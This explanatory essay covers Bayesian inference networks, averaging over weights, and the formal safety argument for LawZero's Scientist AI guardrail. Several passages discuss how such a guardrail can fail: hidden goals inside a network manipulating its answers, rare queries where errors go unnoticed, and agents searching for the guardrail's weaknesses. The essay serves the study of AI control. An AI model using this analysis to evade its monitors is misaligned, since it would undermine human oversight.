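# Averaging over the weights of neural networks trained to output Bayesian posteriors

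## What an inference network computes, and the uncertainty it leaves out

An inference network is a neural network trained to output Bayesian probabilities. It takes in a question and some data and estimates how probable an answer is given those data. Scientists use such networks to fit simulators in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a safe AI system around one.

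A neural network's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which a large network has billions. Many different weight settings usually do about equally well in training, but they can still disagree on inputs that training did not cover. Developers normally keep one setting. They could instead average over weights, which means running many settings on the same question and combining their answers in proportion to how probable each setting is. An inference network already expresses uncertainty about the world, so whether this averaging adds anything depends on what exactly the network computes.

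### Bayesian inference with one coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time, and the two hypotheses are equally probable before any flips. Three flips give three heads. Which kind of coin is it, and how probable is another head?

The calculation starts from the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in: 0.5 and 0.5. It also needs the likelihood, the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Three heads have probability 0.5³ = 0.125 with the fair coin and 0.9³ = 0.729 with the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

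P(biased | three heads) = (0.5 × 0.729) / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125) ≈ 0.854

This number is the posterior probability of the biased coin. To predict the next flip, one averages the two coins' predictions, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

P(head | three heads) = 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.841

The 84.1% probability of heads matches neither coin's own rate because it combines the randomness of the flip, which would remain even if the coin's type were known, with ignorance about which coin it is. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga et al., 2020) calls the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second, which comes from a lack of data, epistemic uncertainty. More flips would reduce the epistemic uncertainty. A statistician could also ignore it by using point estimation, which *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*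 (Delaunoy, 2024) describes as finding the parameter values that bring the model closest to the data. Here, point estimation would select the biased coin and predict heads with probability 0.9.

Once the prior and the data are fixed, 0.841 follows by arithmetic. An inference network's target posterior is the exact value it should approximate, whether that is the probability of a hypothesis or, as here, of a prediction. This one is easy to compute because there are only two hypotheses, but real problems are rarely so simple. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The probability that the grass is wet if it has rained is easy to state. Computing the probability that it has rained if the grass is wet requires summing over every other cause, such as snow or sprinklers, and over whatever else the question leaves unstated. The number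 of combinations grows exponentially, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

### Training a network to return the posterior

Older methods approximate the sum from scratch for each dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for instance, moves through the space of hypotheses and collects samples from the posterior, which can take a long time. In amortized inference, developers instead train a network once on a large number of simulated problems. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then needs very little to handle each new problem. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) compares this with the language model BLOOM, which took more than a million GPU-hours to train and can then generate text on a single GPU.

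The coin example shows why this works. A program picks a coin according to the prior and flips it four times. The network receives the first three results and outputs a probability for the fourth. The program scores the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual fourth result. About 42.7% of the simulated runs begin with three heads, and in about 84.1% of those the fourth flip is also a head. The average score is lowest when the output matches that frequency, so training pushes the output for three heads toward 0.841 without anyone applying Bayes' rule. After training, the network produces this probability in one forward pass (a single run of an input through the network).

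Neural posterior estimation applies this recipe to scientific simulators. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, demonstrate it on a thrown ball. The unknown is the angle of the throw, the observation is the distance, and tailwind and measurement error add noise. They drew 1,000 angles from a prior, simulated a throw for each, and trained an inference network q on the pairs by minimizing the average of −log q(angle | distance). Given a distance, the network outputs a distribution over angles. For 13 metres the distribution has two peaks, because a low throw and a high one can both land there, and a single best guess would miss one of them.

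A prior-data fitted network outputs the posterior predictive directly, without first computing a posterior over hypotheses. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The network takes as input an entire dataset and a new unlabeled point. In training, a program repeatedly draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides some of the labels and scores the network's predictions for them, as the coin program above does on a small scale. The paper showed that the training loss equals, up to a constant, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact predictive distribution and the network's output. That divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. On a type of problem with a known exact answer, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost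 indistinguishable from the correct ones. On a harder version with no closed formula, the network came closer to the target than the standard approximations did and ran more than 200 times faster.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are suited to problems where candidates can be scored but examples drawn from the target are unavailable. The score is the prior times the likelihood, which avoids the difficult step of dividing by the total. For the coin, the scores are 0.3645 (biased) and 0.0625 (fair), so training should lead the network to generate "biased" about 5.8 times as often as "fair". Bengio and colleagues stress that the loss is exactly zero only when the network reproduces the desired distribution. Because the method needs only scores, it is attractive for scientific theories, which are hard to find but comparatively easy to evaluate.

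Amortization has a drawback in all its forms because the network learns from simulated cases. Shreshtth and colleagues note that the network's accuracy and stability deteriorate when the real data come from a different process than the training data.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Write D for the data, x for a question, y for an answer and h for a hypothesis about the world. The target posterior is an average over hypotheses:

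P(y | x, D) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) P(h | D)

An inference network with weights w outputs Q_w(y | x), a single number that approximates this sum. (The data D are either part of the input, as with the coin, or fixed before training and absorbed into the weights.) The output therefore accounts for uncertainty about h but not about w, because training produces one value of w and the developers use it as if it were the only candidate. Jospin and colleagues call this a point estimate of the network's parameters, which discards every other setting. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) describes the same practice for those networks: after training, "the network is treated as fixed".

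To include the second uncertainty one needs a weight distribution, p(w | T), which assigns a probability to each weight setting in view of the training set T. The averaged prediction is then

Q̄(y | x) = ∫ Q_w(y | x) p(w | T) dw

In practice one draws M weight settings from the distribution and takes the mean of their M outputs.

Two trained networks might return 0.79 and 0.89 as the probability that a coin lands heads again after three heads. Each figure expresses uncertainty about the coin, while the gap between them reflects uncertainty about the weights. Neither figure alone shows that gap, and neither does their mean, 0.84, which would be the same if both networks had returned 0.84. To see how far the networks disagree, one must look at the spread of their outputs as well as the average.

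With three flips, such a gap would soon close, because there are only eight possible sequences and training covers each of them many times. With twenty flips, there are more than a million. Most never occur in a training set of moderate size, so two weight settings that match on every training sequence may differ on the others.

The two levels are easy to confuse when the hypotheses about the world are themselves neural networks. Müller and colleagues trained some of their networks on datasets generated by small random neural networks. The output of a network trained this way approximates an average over the weights of the small networks, which are the hypotheses h, the possible sources of the data. The large network that computes the average still has one setting of its own weights.

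There are two common ways to obtain a weight distribution. The first is to use a Bayesian neural network, which Jospin and colleagues define as a stochastic neural network trained by Bayesian inference. Its designers choose a prior over weights and update it by how well each setting fits the training set, just as the coin calculation updated the odds on two coins. With so many weights the exact update is intractable, so they approximate it by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution. The second is to use an ensemble. Developers train several networks, called members, separately, typically from different random starting points, and average their outputs. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) describes ensembles as a crude approximation of Bayesian neural networks.

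### Computational uncertainty

Researchers usually call uncertainty about the weights of a network trained on real observations epistemic, because more observations would narrow it. The label fits less well for an inference network trained on simulations, where the uncertainty comes from limited computation. Observing a fourth head would move the target posterior for the next flip from 0.841 to about 0.865. Another million simulated runs would leave the target at 0.841 and could only bring the network's output closer to it.

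Delaunoy and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for the uncertainty that arises because the training set does not fully determine the network's weights. It is most serious when each simulation takes a lot of computation. In cosmology, the source of one of their test problems, a researcher may be able to run only a few hundred simulations. Many networks then fit those simulations equally well but give very different answers on other data.

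They take the term from Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), who gave it an exact form in a simpler setting in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its posterior has a formula. With n data points, the formula requires solving n linear equations, which takes too much computation when n is large, so people stop early or simplify the calculation, then use the approximate posterior as if it were exact. The method of Wenger and colleagues puts a prior on the solution of the equations and treats each step of the solver as an observation of that solution. The resulting variance is the sum of two terms, one due to limited data and one due to the unfinished calculation. The second term shrinks with each step and disappears after n steps. Wenger and colleagues also proved that the combined variance gives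 a tight worst-case bound on the error of the method's average prediction.

The Gaussian-process result does not carry over directly to neural networks, because it relies on predictions that are linear in the unknown quantities, and a neural network's output is not linear in its weights. A weight distribution can still represent computational uncertainty, but the prior over weights and the approximation limit how well it does so.

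### The Scientist AI proposal

These distinctions bear on safety in LawZero's Scientist AI. Its designers worry that current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody specified, so they want a system that explains and predicts without preferring one outcome to another. The 2025 version, by Bengio and colleagues, has two parts. A world model generates causal theories, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability, under a prior that favours short ones. An inference machine, a second neural network, learns from synthetic cases that the world model produces and answers questions with the posterior predictive. When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail for other AI systems, it estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a rule blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

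The design is Bayesian to prevent overconfidence. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the system should report the average risk instead of settling on one explanation. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not push a network to spread probability across explanations in this way. They also distinguish their plan from most earlier work on Bayesian deep learning, which tried to represent a distribution over a network's weights. Their world model is "a neural network (not a distribution over neural networks)" that represents a distribution over causal models. The inference machine is also a single network, so in the notation above, the design averages over h but uses a single value of w.

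The 2026 version keeps this feature. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single Predictor, Q, which approximates the posterior P_n given n observations. Q can refine an answer by averaging over intermediate statements that another component proposes, but those statements are again about the world. The paper also uses a distribution over Predictors to describe the randomness that training gets from the initial weights, the order of the data and the noise in the updates. This distribution is used in a theorem about how rarely training yields a dangerous Predictor, and the developers would still deploy a single Predictor.

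In 2025 Bengio and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error that finite training leaves in the network. Training may miss a whole group of probable theories, or it may find the group but get the probabilities slightly wrong. For the first, they suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, though they concede that only trying every theory would guarantee a complete search. For the second, they propose using established techniques for estimating a predictor's error to put a confidence interval around each probability. They prefer to call this kind of uncertainty computational rather than epistemic, because it shrinks with more computation, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from insufficient data. They add that the two are related, because the extra computation consists of training on more synthetic examples.

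A guardrail could use the interval to be more cautious. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and the network returns 0.6% with an interval from 0.2% to 2%. The guardrail would allow the action if it used only the estimate, but block it if it used the upper end of the interval. How much protection this gives depends on what the interval covers. An interval that reflects only small errors about known theories can be narrow and still miss the true value if no one has found the theory that predicts the harm.

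The later paper contains a hint of how a single network could produce such intervals. Bengio and colleagues allow questions about the target posterior itself, such as "is P_n(y | x) less than b?". The data and the prior determine the answer, so a network with unlimited computation would reply yes or no with certainty. Any uncertainty in the reply therefore reflects a lack of computation. For the coin, one could ask whether the exact probability of a fourth head is below 0.78, and whether it is below 0.90. If the network returns 5% and 95%, it has in effect given a 90% interval from 0.78 to 0.90. These replies separate the two uncertainties, which the direct answer cannot do because even its correct value, 0.841, is well short of certainty.

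This is still a sketch, and Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that he had a recipe for training the uncertainty prediction, and that the formal safety guarantee does not depend on it. Questions of this kind are also limited in what they can reveal, because the estimate and the interval come from the same weight setting, and a fault in that setting can distort both.

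## Whether a unique correct answer leaves only one possible network

LawZero's researchers give a reason to think one network is enough. If training has a single best outcome, and that outcome fixes the answer to every question, then a network that reaches it cannot vary its answers to pursue a goal. Averaging over weights would change nothing, because every perfectly trained network would give the same answers. This reasoning assumes perfect training, which real networks don't reach. Bengio and colleagues offered a separate argument for real networks in 2026, which depends on how rare dangerous networks are.

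### The uniqueness argument

The first premise is that the training objective has a single optimum, as the GFlowNet loss does. The 2026 framework of Bengio and colleagues turns this into a formal requirement. An objective J gives every predictor Q a loss of zero or more, and

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = P_n(y | x) for every query (x, y)

where P_n is the target posterior and a query pairs a question x with a possible answer y. The requirement also covers the approach to the minimum: if the loss shrinks toward zero, the answer to each query must approach the target. It sets no speed for this, so some answers may arrive much later than others.

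The second premise is that the target posterior gives only one answer to each query. The conditional probability P(y | x) is the ratio P(x and y) / P(x), which has a single value unless P(x) is zero. In the coin example, both hypotheses give zero probability to a coin landing on its edge. The probability that the fourth flip is a head, given that the third landed on its edge, is therefore 0/0, and no number counts as wrong in training. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated such questions as a vulnerability, because a hidden process inside the network could choose whichever number had its desired effect. Their remedy was to detect contradictory questions and refuse to answer them.

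Bengio and colleagues preserve the second premise for self-fulfilling forecasts by making the published number part of the question. If a published forecast of 80% for a bank failure would alarm depositors and one of 20% would reassure them, either could turn out to be right. The network therefore estimates how probable the failure is if the system publishes 20%, and separately how probable it is if the system publishes 80%, and each of these questions has one answer. Ordinary code outside the network, which people can audit, chooses which forecast to publish.

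These premises imply that a network at the optimum cannot choose its answers to manipulate anyone, because it can give only one answer to each query. If the target for a query is 0.4, the network returns 0.4, even if 0.7 would have influenced events differently. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a real network "will not be a global optimum", but they expected more computation to bring it closer to the unique solution.

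The 2026 version includes a similar limit result, in which the risk from the deployed system approaches the risk from the same system running on the exact posterior as training continues. The result requires the network to become accurate and the exact posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list the second requirement as an additional assumption, because many releases that are each acceptable could add up to a large effect. The result also leaves a practical question open, since developers will deploy a network after a finite amount of training.

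### From one function to many networks

In the 2026 framework, a predictor is a function, which can be pictured as a table with a probability for every query. Only one table meets the requirement on J, but developers adjust weights, and many weight settings can produce the same table. For example, in a hidden layer with ten units, swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's output the same for every input. Ten different units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so at least that many weight settings produce the same table.

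This kind of multiplicity does not affect the answers, because averaging the outputs of equivalent weight settings gives the same answer as any one of them. But two networks can have very different weights and agree on everything, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide to how much their outputs differ.

Queries that training neglects are a bigger problem. Bengio and colleagues define the objective as a weighted average of losses on individual queries,

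J(Q) = E_{(x,y)∼π}[ J_(x,y)(Q) ]

where π is the distribution from which training draws its queries. If a query has no weight under π, the loss is the same whatever the network answers. J then has many minimizers, and the first premise fails.

Suppose developers train networks on coin sequences of up to 20 flips and then test them on a sequence of 30. The first 20 flips contain 14 heads and 6 tails, and the last ten are all heads. A network that applies Bayes' rule to all 30 flips gives a probability of 0.895 for another head. A network that reads only the first 20 flips gives 0.577. A third network might give 0.01 for any sequence longer than 20. All three can reach the lowest possible loss, because training included no sequence on which they differ. Their weights therefore belong to the same equal-loss set, the set of weight settings that score equally well, or nearly so, on the training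 objective.

Developers could include longer sequences, but a training run would visit only some of the billion or so that have 30 flips. Even if every query has positive weight under π, so that J has a unique minimum, the network's answers to the unvisited queries depend on how it generalizes from the others. Which of several rules it learns may depend on the random seed.

Safety depends mainly on whether the neglected questions include ones about harm. The 2026 framework therefore has a safety-query coverage requirement, under which the questions the guardrail relies on must together receive at least a share τ_s of the training weight. The designers choose τ_s. These questions include every question about the effect of releasing an answer that could change the probability of the harm. The requirement applies to the whole class, so an individual hazard can still have very little weight.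 If questions about harm fill 5% of training and one unusual hazard accounts for a millionth of those, it gets one training query in 20 million.

### How much error a small loss allows

Even with good coverage, a network with finite training has a positive loss, and many functions share any given positive loss. Suppose a network's mean squared error against the target posterior is 0.0001. If the error were spread evenly, every answer would be off by one percentage point, which would be harmless for most purposes. But the error could also be concentrated. Each query with an error above 0.5 contributes more than 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, so the share of such queries can be at most

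0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004

That is 0.04% of queries, or 400 in a million. A network could be almost exactly right on the other 999,600.

Much smaller errors can make a guardrail fail. Under the 1% limit used earlier, an action with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm is allowed, even if the posterior probability of harm is 5%. The error is only 0.045 and its square about 0.002, so a network with a mean squared error of 0.0001 could make this mistake on almost 5% of queries. A logarithmic loss penalizes such an error more heavily because the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. But this loss is still averaged over queries, so it can be low even if a few individual losses are large.

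The coverage requirement limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose questions about harm have 5% of the training weight and all of the network's error falls on them. An overall mean squared error of 0.0001 then becomes 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002 on those questions, and the network's answers to up to 0.8% of them could be wrong by more than 0.5. If they had half of the training weight, the figure would be 0.08%.

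Bengio and colleagues' accuracy guarantee also holds only on average. They define a failure of "epistemic caution" as a confident answer where the posterior is not confident. At a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, the network fails if it answers above 95% when the target is below 90%, or below 5% when the target is above 10%. They prove that the share of deployment queries with such failures approaches zero as training continues, assuming that the network converges to the target on all but a vanishing share of those queries. They write that after any fixed amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested.

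Rare errors matter more when an agent searches for them. If a guardrail is badly wrong on 400 queries in a million, an agent that submits 10,000 candidate actions from the same distribution will find about four such errors by chance. An agent that looks for weaknesses could find more. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument.

The harm from errors also depends on which questions they affect. Four hundred mistakes scattered over unrelated questions might cause little harm, but the same number could hide every hazard in one dangerous plan.

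### Loss bands and the safety theorem

The 2026 safety argument relies on this difference, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical version of it. Training begins with random weights, which are very unlikely to encode a persistent goal, because pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices. The target has no goals either. The difficulty is ensuring that the network does not acquire one between this random start and the target.

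In Bengio and colleagues' formal version, the designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system taking actions that reduce people's ability to shut it down. The guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least α compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so doubling a small probability adds about 0.69.) A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

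This definition refers only to behaviour. A network with a hidden goal and a network with an unlucky blind spot both count as dangerous if they increase risk by the same amount. The calculation uses P_n, so it misses any hazard that the data and the prior do not reveal.

Training is partly random, so the network at training step t is a draw from a distribution ν_t, where ν_0 is the distribution of freshly initialized networks. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of the loss into narrow intervals of equal width, called loss bands. The predictors in a band all have nearly the same loss, so they form a set of functions analogous to an equal-loss set of weights.

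Two numbers then describe how common dangerous predictors are. In each band, some fraction of the freshly initialized networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may favour dangerous networks over others with the same loss. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it can multiply the dangerous fraction, in any band and at any step. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor at step t ≤ C_bad × R_shell

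To prove it, write A for the set of dangerous predictors and B for a band. The probability of drawing a dangerous predictor is a sum over bands:

ν_t(A) = Σ_B ν_t(A | B) ν_t(B)

The dangerous fraction ν_t(A | B) is at most C_bad × ν_0(A | B) by the definition of C_bad, and ν_0(A | B) is at most R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The dangerous fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to one, so the whole sum has the same bound.

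Suppose that in each band, at most one initialized network in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. Then the chance that the network is dangerous is at most one in a million at every step, however training moves networks between bands. Unlike the limit result, the theorem applies even to networks that are still far from the target.

The proof uses no facts about neural networks. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the limit on how far training can favour dangerous networks. They formally require only that C_bad be finite, and a finite number can be so large that the bound exceeds one and rules nothing out. The protection therefore depends on the arguments that both numbers in the bound are small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the result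 "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

For C_bad, the main argument is that training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers on the world. The training signal therefore does not select for dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if dangerousness correlated with something the optimizer does respond to.

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe psychological harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical responses for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the networks in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

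0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Such a number would stay negligible even if C_bad were enormous. But they warn that the 1% is only illustrative, that the theorem does not assume independence, and that R_shell is the true fraction of networks that make the whole pattern of errors.

### Whether dangerous networks are really that rare

Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, because they use the same internal features to answer many queries. For example, after one particular sequence of 20 coin flips, the network that reads only the first 20 returns 0.577 for all 1,024 ways the next ten can land, and none of these answers is exactly right. A calculation that assumed independence would make 1,024 matching errors seem extremely unlikely, but they all occur because the network does not read the later flips.

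The chatbot figure changes just as drastically. If one network in 1,000 judges all 10,000 responses by a single feature that doesn't detect gradual manipulation, at least that fraction of networks approves every response. The dangerous fraction is then at least 10^−3 instead of 10^−20,000, no matter how reliable the other networks are.

Scientist AI depends on shared features. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn one representation of a claim and use it across paraphrases, translations and sources, and they hope it will learn what factual statements mean in this way. They argue that sharing the representation also protects against systematic misreadings, because a misreading that helped to bring about H would usually conflict with related statements and raise the loss. This argument is plausible for an error that affects many ordinary questions, but weaker for one confined to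 hazards that training rarely covers, because such an error adds little to the average loss.

An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces independence with a geometric argument. All predictors in a band have about the same total loss but distribute their errors differently over queries, so they can be pictured as points on a sphere with one dimension for each query. If there are 10,000 queries, of which 100 matter for H, and the points are spread evenly over the sphere, those 100 queries account for 1% of the squared error on average. If harm requires them to account for at least 5%, the formula in the appendix puts the dangerous fraction of predictors below 10^−89. With more queries and the same percentages, the fraction would be even smaller.

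The calculation assumes that training penalizes errors on every query equally. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful networks can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along flat directions, meaning changes to the network that barely affect its loss. Suppose each of the 100 critical queries has only a hundredth of the training weight of any other query. The same loss then allows squared errors 100 times as large on them. Their average share of the squared error rises from 1% to about 50%, far above the 5% needed for harm, so a typical network in the band would be dangerous. Neglected queries thus weaken both arguments, because they allow large errors and make it less surprising if those errors fall on the hazards that matter.

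The even spread is also doubtful because a network can have far fewer weights than there are queries. The sphere has roughly as many dimensions as there are queries, a number Bengio and colleagues call typically astronomical. A network with a billion weights can vary in at most a billion independent directions, so its answers to a much larger number of queries have to be related. The appendix includes a correction term for the difference between evenly spread predictors and real initialized networks, but gives no numerical estimate of it. A large enough correction would cancel the advantage from the high dimension.

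Bengio and colleagues suggest that initialization could help rather than hurt, because a new network whose outputs start near 0.5 is unlikely to give an action the very low harm probability needed for approval. This works for a guardrail that checks the probability of harm itself. But their formal rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it does not. A network that returns 0.5 in both cases predicts no increase, so the rule approves every answer for any α above zero. If the chatbot's guardrail followed this rule, an untrained network would let every response through. This would require no coordination between errors, and R_shell could be close to one because it is the largest dangerous fraction in any band.

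A sharper bound in the appendix avoids part of this problem. It estimates the danger separately for each band and weights each estimate by the probability that training is in that band, so a high fraction of dangerous networks at the start matters little once training has reached lower losses. The bound leaves open the harder question of how common dangerous networks are among accurate ones.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, so this question cannot be settled by measuring them directly. One obstacle to computing R_shell is that random initialization almost never produces an accurate network, so developers cannot generate a million accurate networks at random and count the dangerous ones. The proposed alternative is to train networks independently and search for dangerous ones within a narrow loss band. Finding many would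 refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

For C_bad, researchers could compare networks with equal loss and check whether anything the optimizer responds to, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which networks are dangerous. If something predicts this strongly, training could favour dangerous networks even though nobody rewards the harm. The test would need a harmless stand-in for danger, and its result would apply to real danger only if both arise in the same way.

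Even if both numbers are small, the theorem applies to a single draw from ν_t, not to the combined answers of several. It also doesn't establish whether dangerous networks from separate training runs would make the same errors. Bengio and colleagues leave deployments in which several predictors interact to future work.

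## The argument for averaging over weights, and the objections to it

The argument for running several networks starts from the equal-loss set, not from the safety theorem, which concerns only one network. Suppose two networks have the same training loss, but for one proposed action the first returns a 0.5% chance of harm and the second returns 5%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action under the first network and block it under the second. Because their losses are equal, the decision depends on the random seed. The mean of the two estimates is 2.75%, so a guardrail that used it would block the action.

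Bengio's early 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* gave a general form of this argument. A system that keeps only one of the explanations that fit the data can be confidently wrong about harm, so Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. The argument also applies to the network that learns the theories' probabilities, because it is one of many networks that would fit its objective.

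### What the average guarantees

For M networks with shares π_1, ..., π_M that add up to one, the integral for the averaged prediction becomes a sum, Q̄(y | x) = Σ_m π_m Q_m(y | x). Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as the special case where one weight setting has all the probability. That would be a good approximation if the data narrowed the weights to one setting, but they argue that neural networks are usually far from this case.

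The log loss of a prediction is −log Q(y | x), where y is the outcome that occurs. Since −log is a convex function, its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

−log Σ_m π_m Q_m(y | x) ≤ Σ_m π_m [−log Q_m(y | x)]

The inequality holds for every query and outcome, so it also holds on average. The averaged predictor's log loss is at most the mean log loss of its members, and is strictly lower whenever they assign different probabilities to an outcome that occurs.

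For the coin that has landed heads three times, the target is 0.841. Two networks that return 0.79 and 0.89 have expected log losses of 0.446 and 0.449. Their mean, 0.84, has a loss of 0.438, almost the lowest possible, because the two errors nearly cancel. If the networks instead return 0.84 and 0.50, their losses are 0.438 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.566. The averaged answer, 0.67, has a loss of 0.513, which is lower than the mean loss but higher than the first network's.

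The guarantee thus compares the average with a member picked at random, not with the best one. Developers who knew which member was best could use it instead. They can compare losses on the queries that training covers, but members of an equal-loss set have the same loss there, and the comparison doesn't show which member is right on other queries. If all members make the same error, the average makes it too.

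### A weight distribution when data are unlimited

When an inference network learns from simulated cases, the distribution over its weights represents only computational uncertainty, which is the uncertainty left after training about which networks compute the right answers.

Bayes' rule shows how the narrowing works. If training uses log loss, the probability that a network assigns to n simulated outcomes is the exponential of minus its total loss. For large n the total is roughly n times the expected loss. The posterior over weights is therefore roughly proportional to prior(w) × exp(−nJ(w)), where J(w) is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The general form is the Gibbs distribution:

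p_β(w) = prior(w) × exp(−βJ(w)) / Z_β

Z_β makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β controls how strongly a higher loss counts against a network, and in the log-loss case it is roughly the number of simulated cases. Other objectives, such as those for GFlowNets, do not directly define a likelihood, but the formula still has a justification. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Gibbs distribution is the unique minimizer of the average loss plus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which penalizes moving away from the prior.

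To see what more training does, compare two weight settings:

p_β(w₁) / p_β(w₂) = [prior(w₁) / prior(w₂)] × exp(−β[J(w₁) − J(w₂)])

If w₁ has the higher loss, the ratio shrinks toward zero as β grows. If the losses are equal, the ratio stays at its prior value for every β.

The same reasoning works for whole sets of networks. Let J* be the lowest loss, ε a small positive number, and A the prior probability of a loss within ε of J*. Before division by Z_β, the settings with losses above J* + 2ε have a total weight of at most exp(−β(J* + 2ε)). The settings within ε of the minimum have a total weight of at least A × exp(−β(J* + ε)). The first total divided by the second is at most exp(−βε) / A, which goes to zero as β grows, provided A is positive. The distribution therefore concentrates on the minimizers of J. (If the minimizers form a set too thin to have any prior probability of its own,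 their shares also depend on how much nearly optimal volume surrounds each of them, which favours wide, flat regions.)

After enough training, the answers therefore vary only on queries where the minimizers differ, which are the queries that J does not test. The three coin networks described earlier give 0.895, 0.577 and 0.01 for the same sequence of 30 flips, and all have the lowest possible loss on sequences of up to 20 flips. If they are the only candidates and the prior gives them equal weight, the averaged answer is 0.494 for every β. The spread is a useful warning, but the average is far from the correct 0.895, and more training on short sequences would not change it.

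Queries that training covers only rarely behave in much the same way until β is very large. Suppose a hazard accounts for one training query in 20 million, and two networks differ only on that query. One gives the correct 5% chance of harm and the other gives 0.5%. The faulty network's excess loss on the query is about 0.071, which raises J by only 0.071 / 20,000,000. If the two networks start out equally probable, the faulty one is still 70% as probable as the accurate one after 100 million simulated cases. Their weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. A developer who kept only one network could easily have kept the faulty one. After a billion cases, the faulty network is only 3% as probable as the accurate one.

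### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

No one can compute the integral over a large network's weights exactly, so approximations have to choose which weight settings to include. Wilson and Izmailov describe the loss as a landscape with many basins, each of which draws in the training runs that start nearby. Many approximations cover only the region around a single solution. Networks from the same basin often give nearly the same answers, so adding another to the average contributes little. Networks from different basins differ more, so Wilson and Izmailov recommend multimodal averaging, which combines networks from several basins.

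Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small problem where 200 long sampling runs gave a nearly exact average. A deep ensemble of 50 networks with the same architecture came close to that average. A standard method that fits a simple distribution around one solution was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help. They concluded that deep ensembles are an approximate form of Bayesian averaging, even though their inventors had presented them as an alternative to it.

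Other researchers had looked for a more exact connection. Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018), in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, changed the training so that each ensemble member stays close to its own random draw from the prior. They argued that very wide networks trained this way are samples from the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, kept the ordinary training and described the ensemble as approximating the posterior with spikes at its local peaks. They called this approximation crude because real peaks have width, and ignoring it can make the epistemic uncertainty much too small. Their correction replaces each spike with a narrow bell curve. The curve's width shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the correction would fade for an inference network with unlimited simulations.

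Wild and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that an ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". They based this on a proof that, in an idealized version of training, each member ends in a given minimum with a probability equal to the share of starting points that lead there, regardless of the minimum's depth. If 90% of starting points lead to a minimum with a loss of 0.1 and 10% to one with a loss of zero, about 90% of a large ensemble's members will end at the worse minimum. A Gibbs distribution with β = 100 and equal prior volume around both minima would instead favour the better one by about 22,000 to one.

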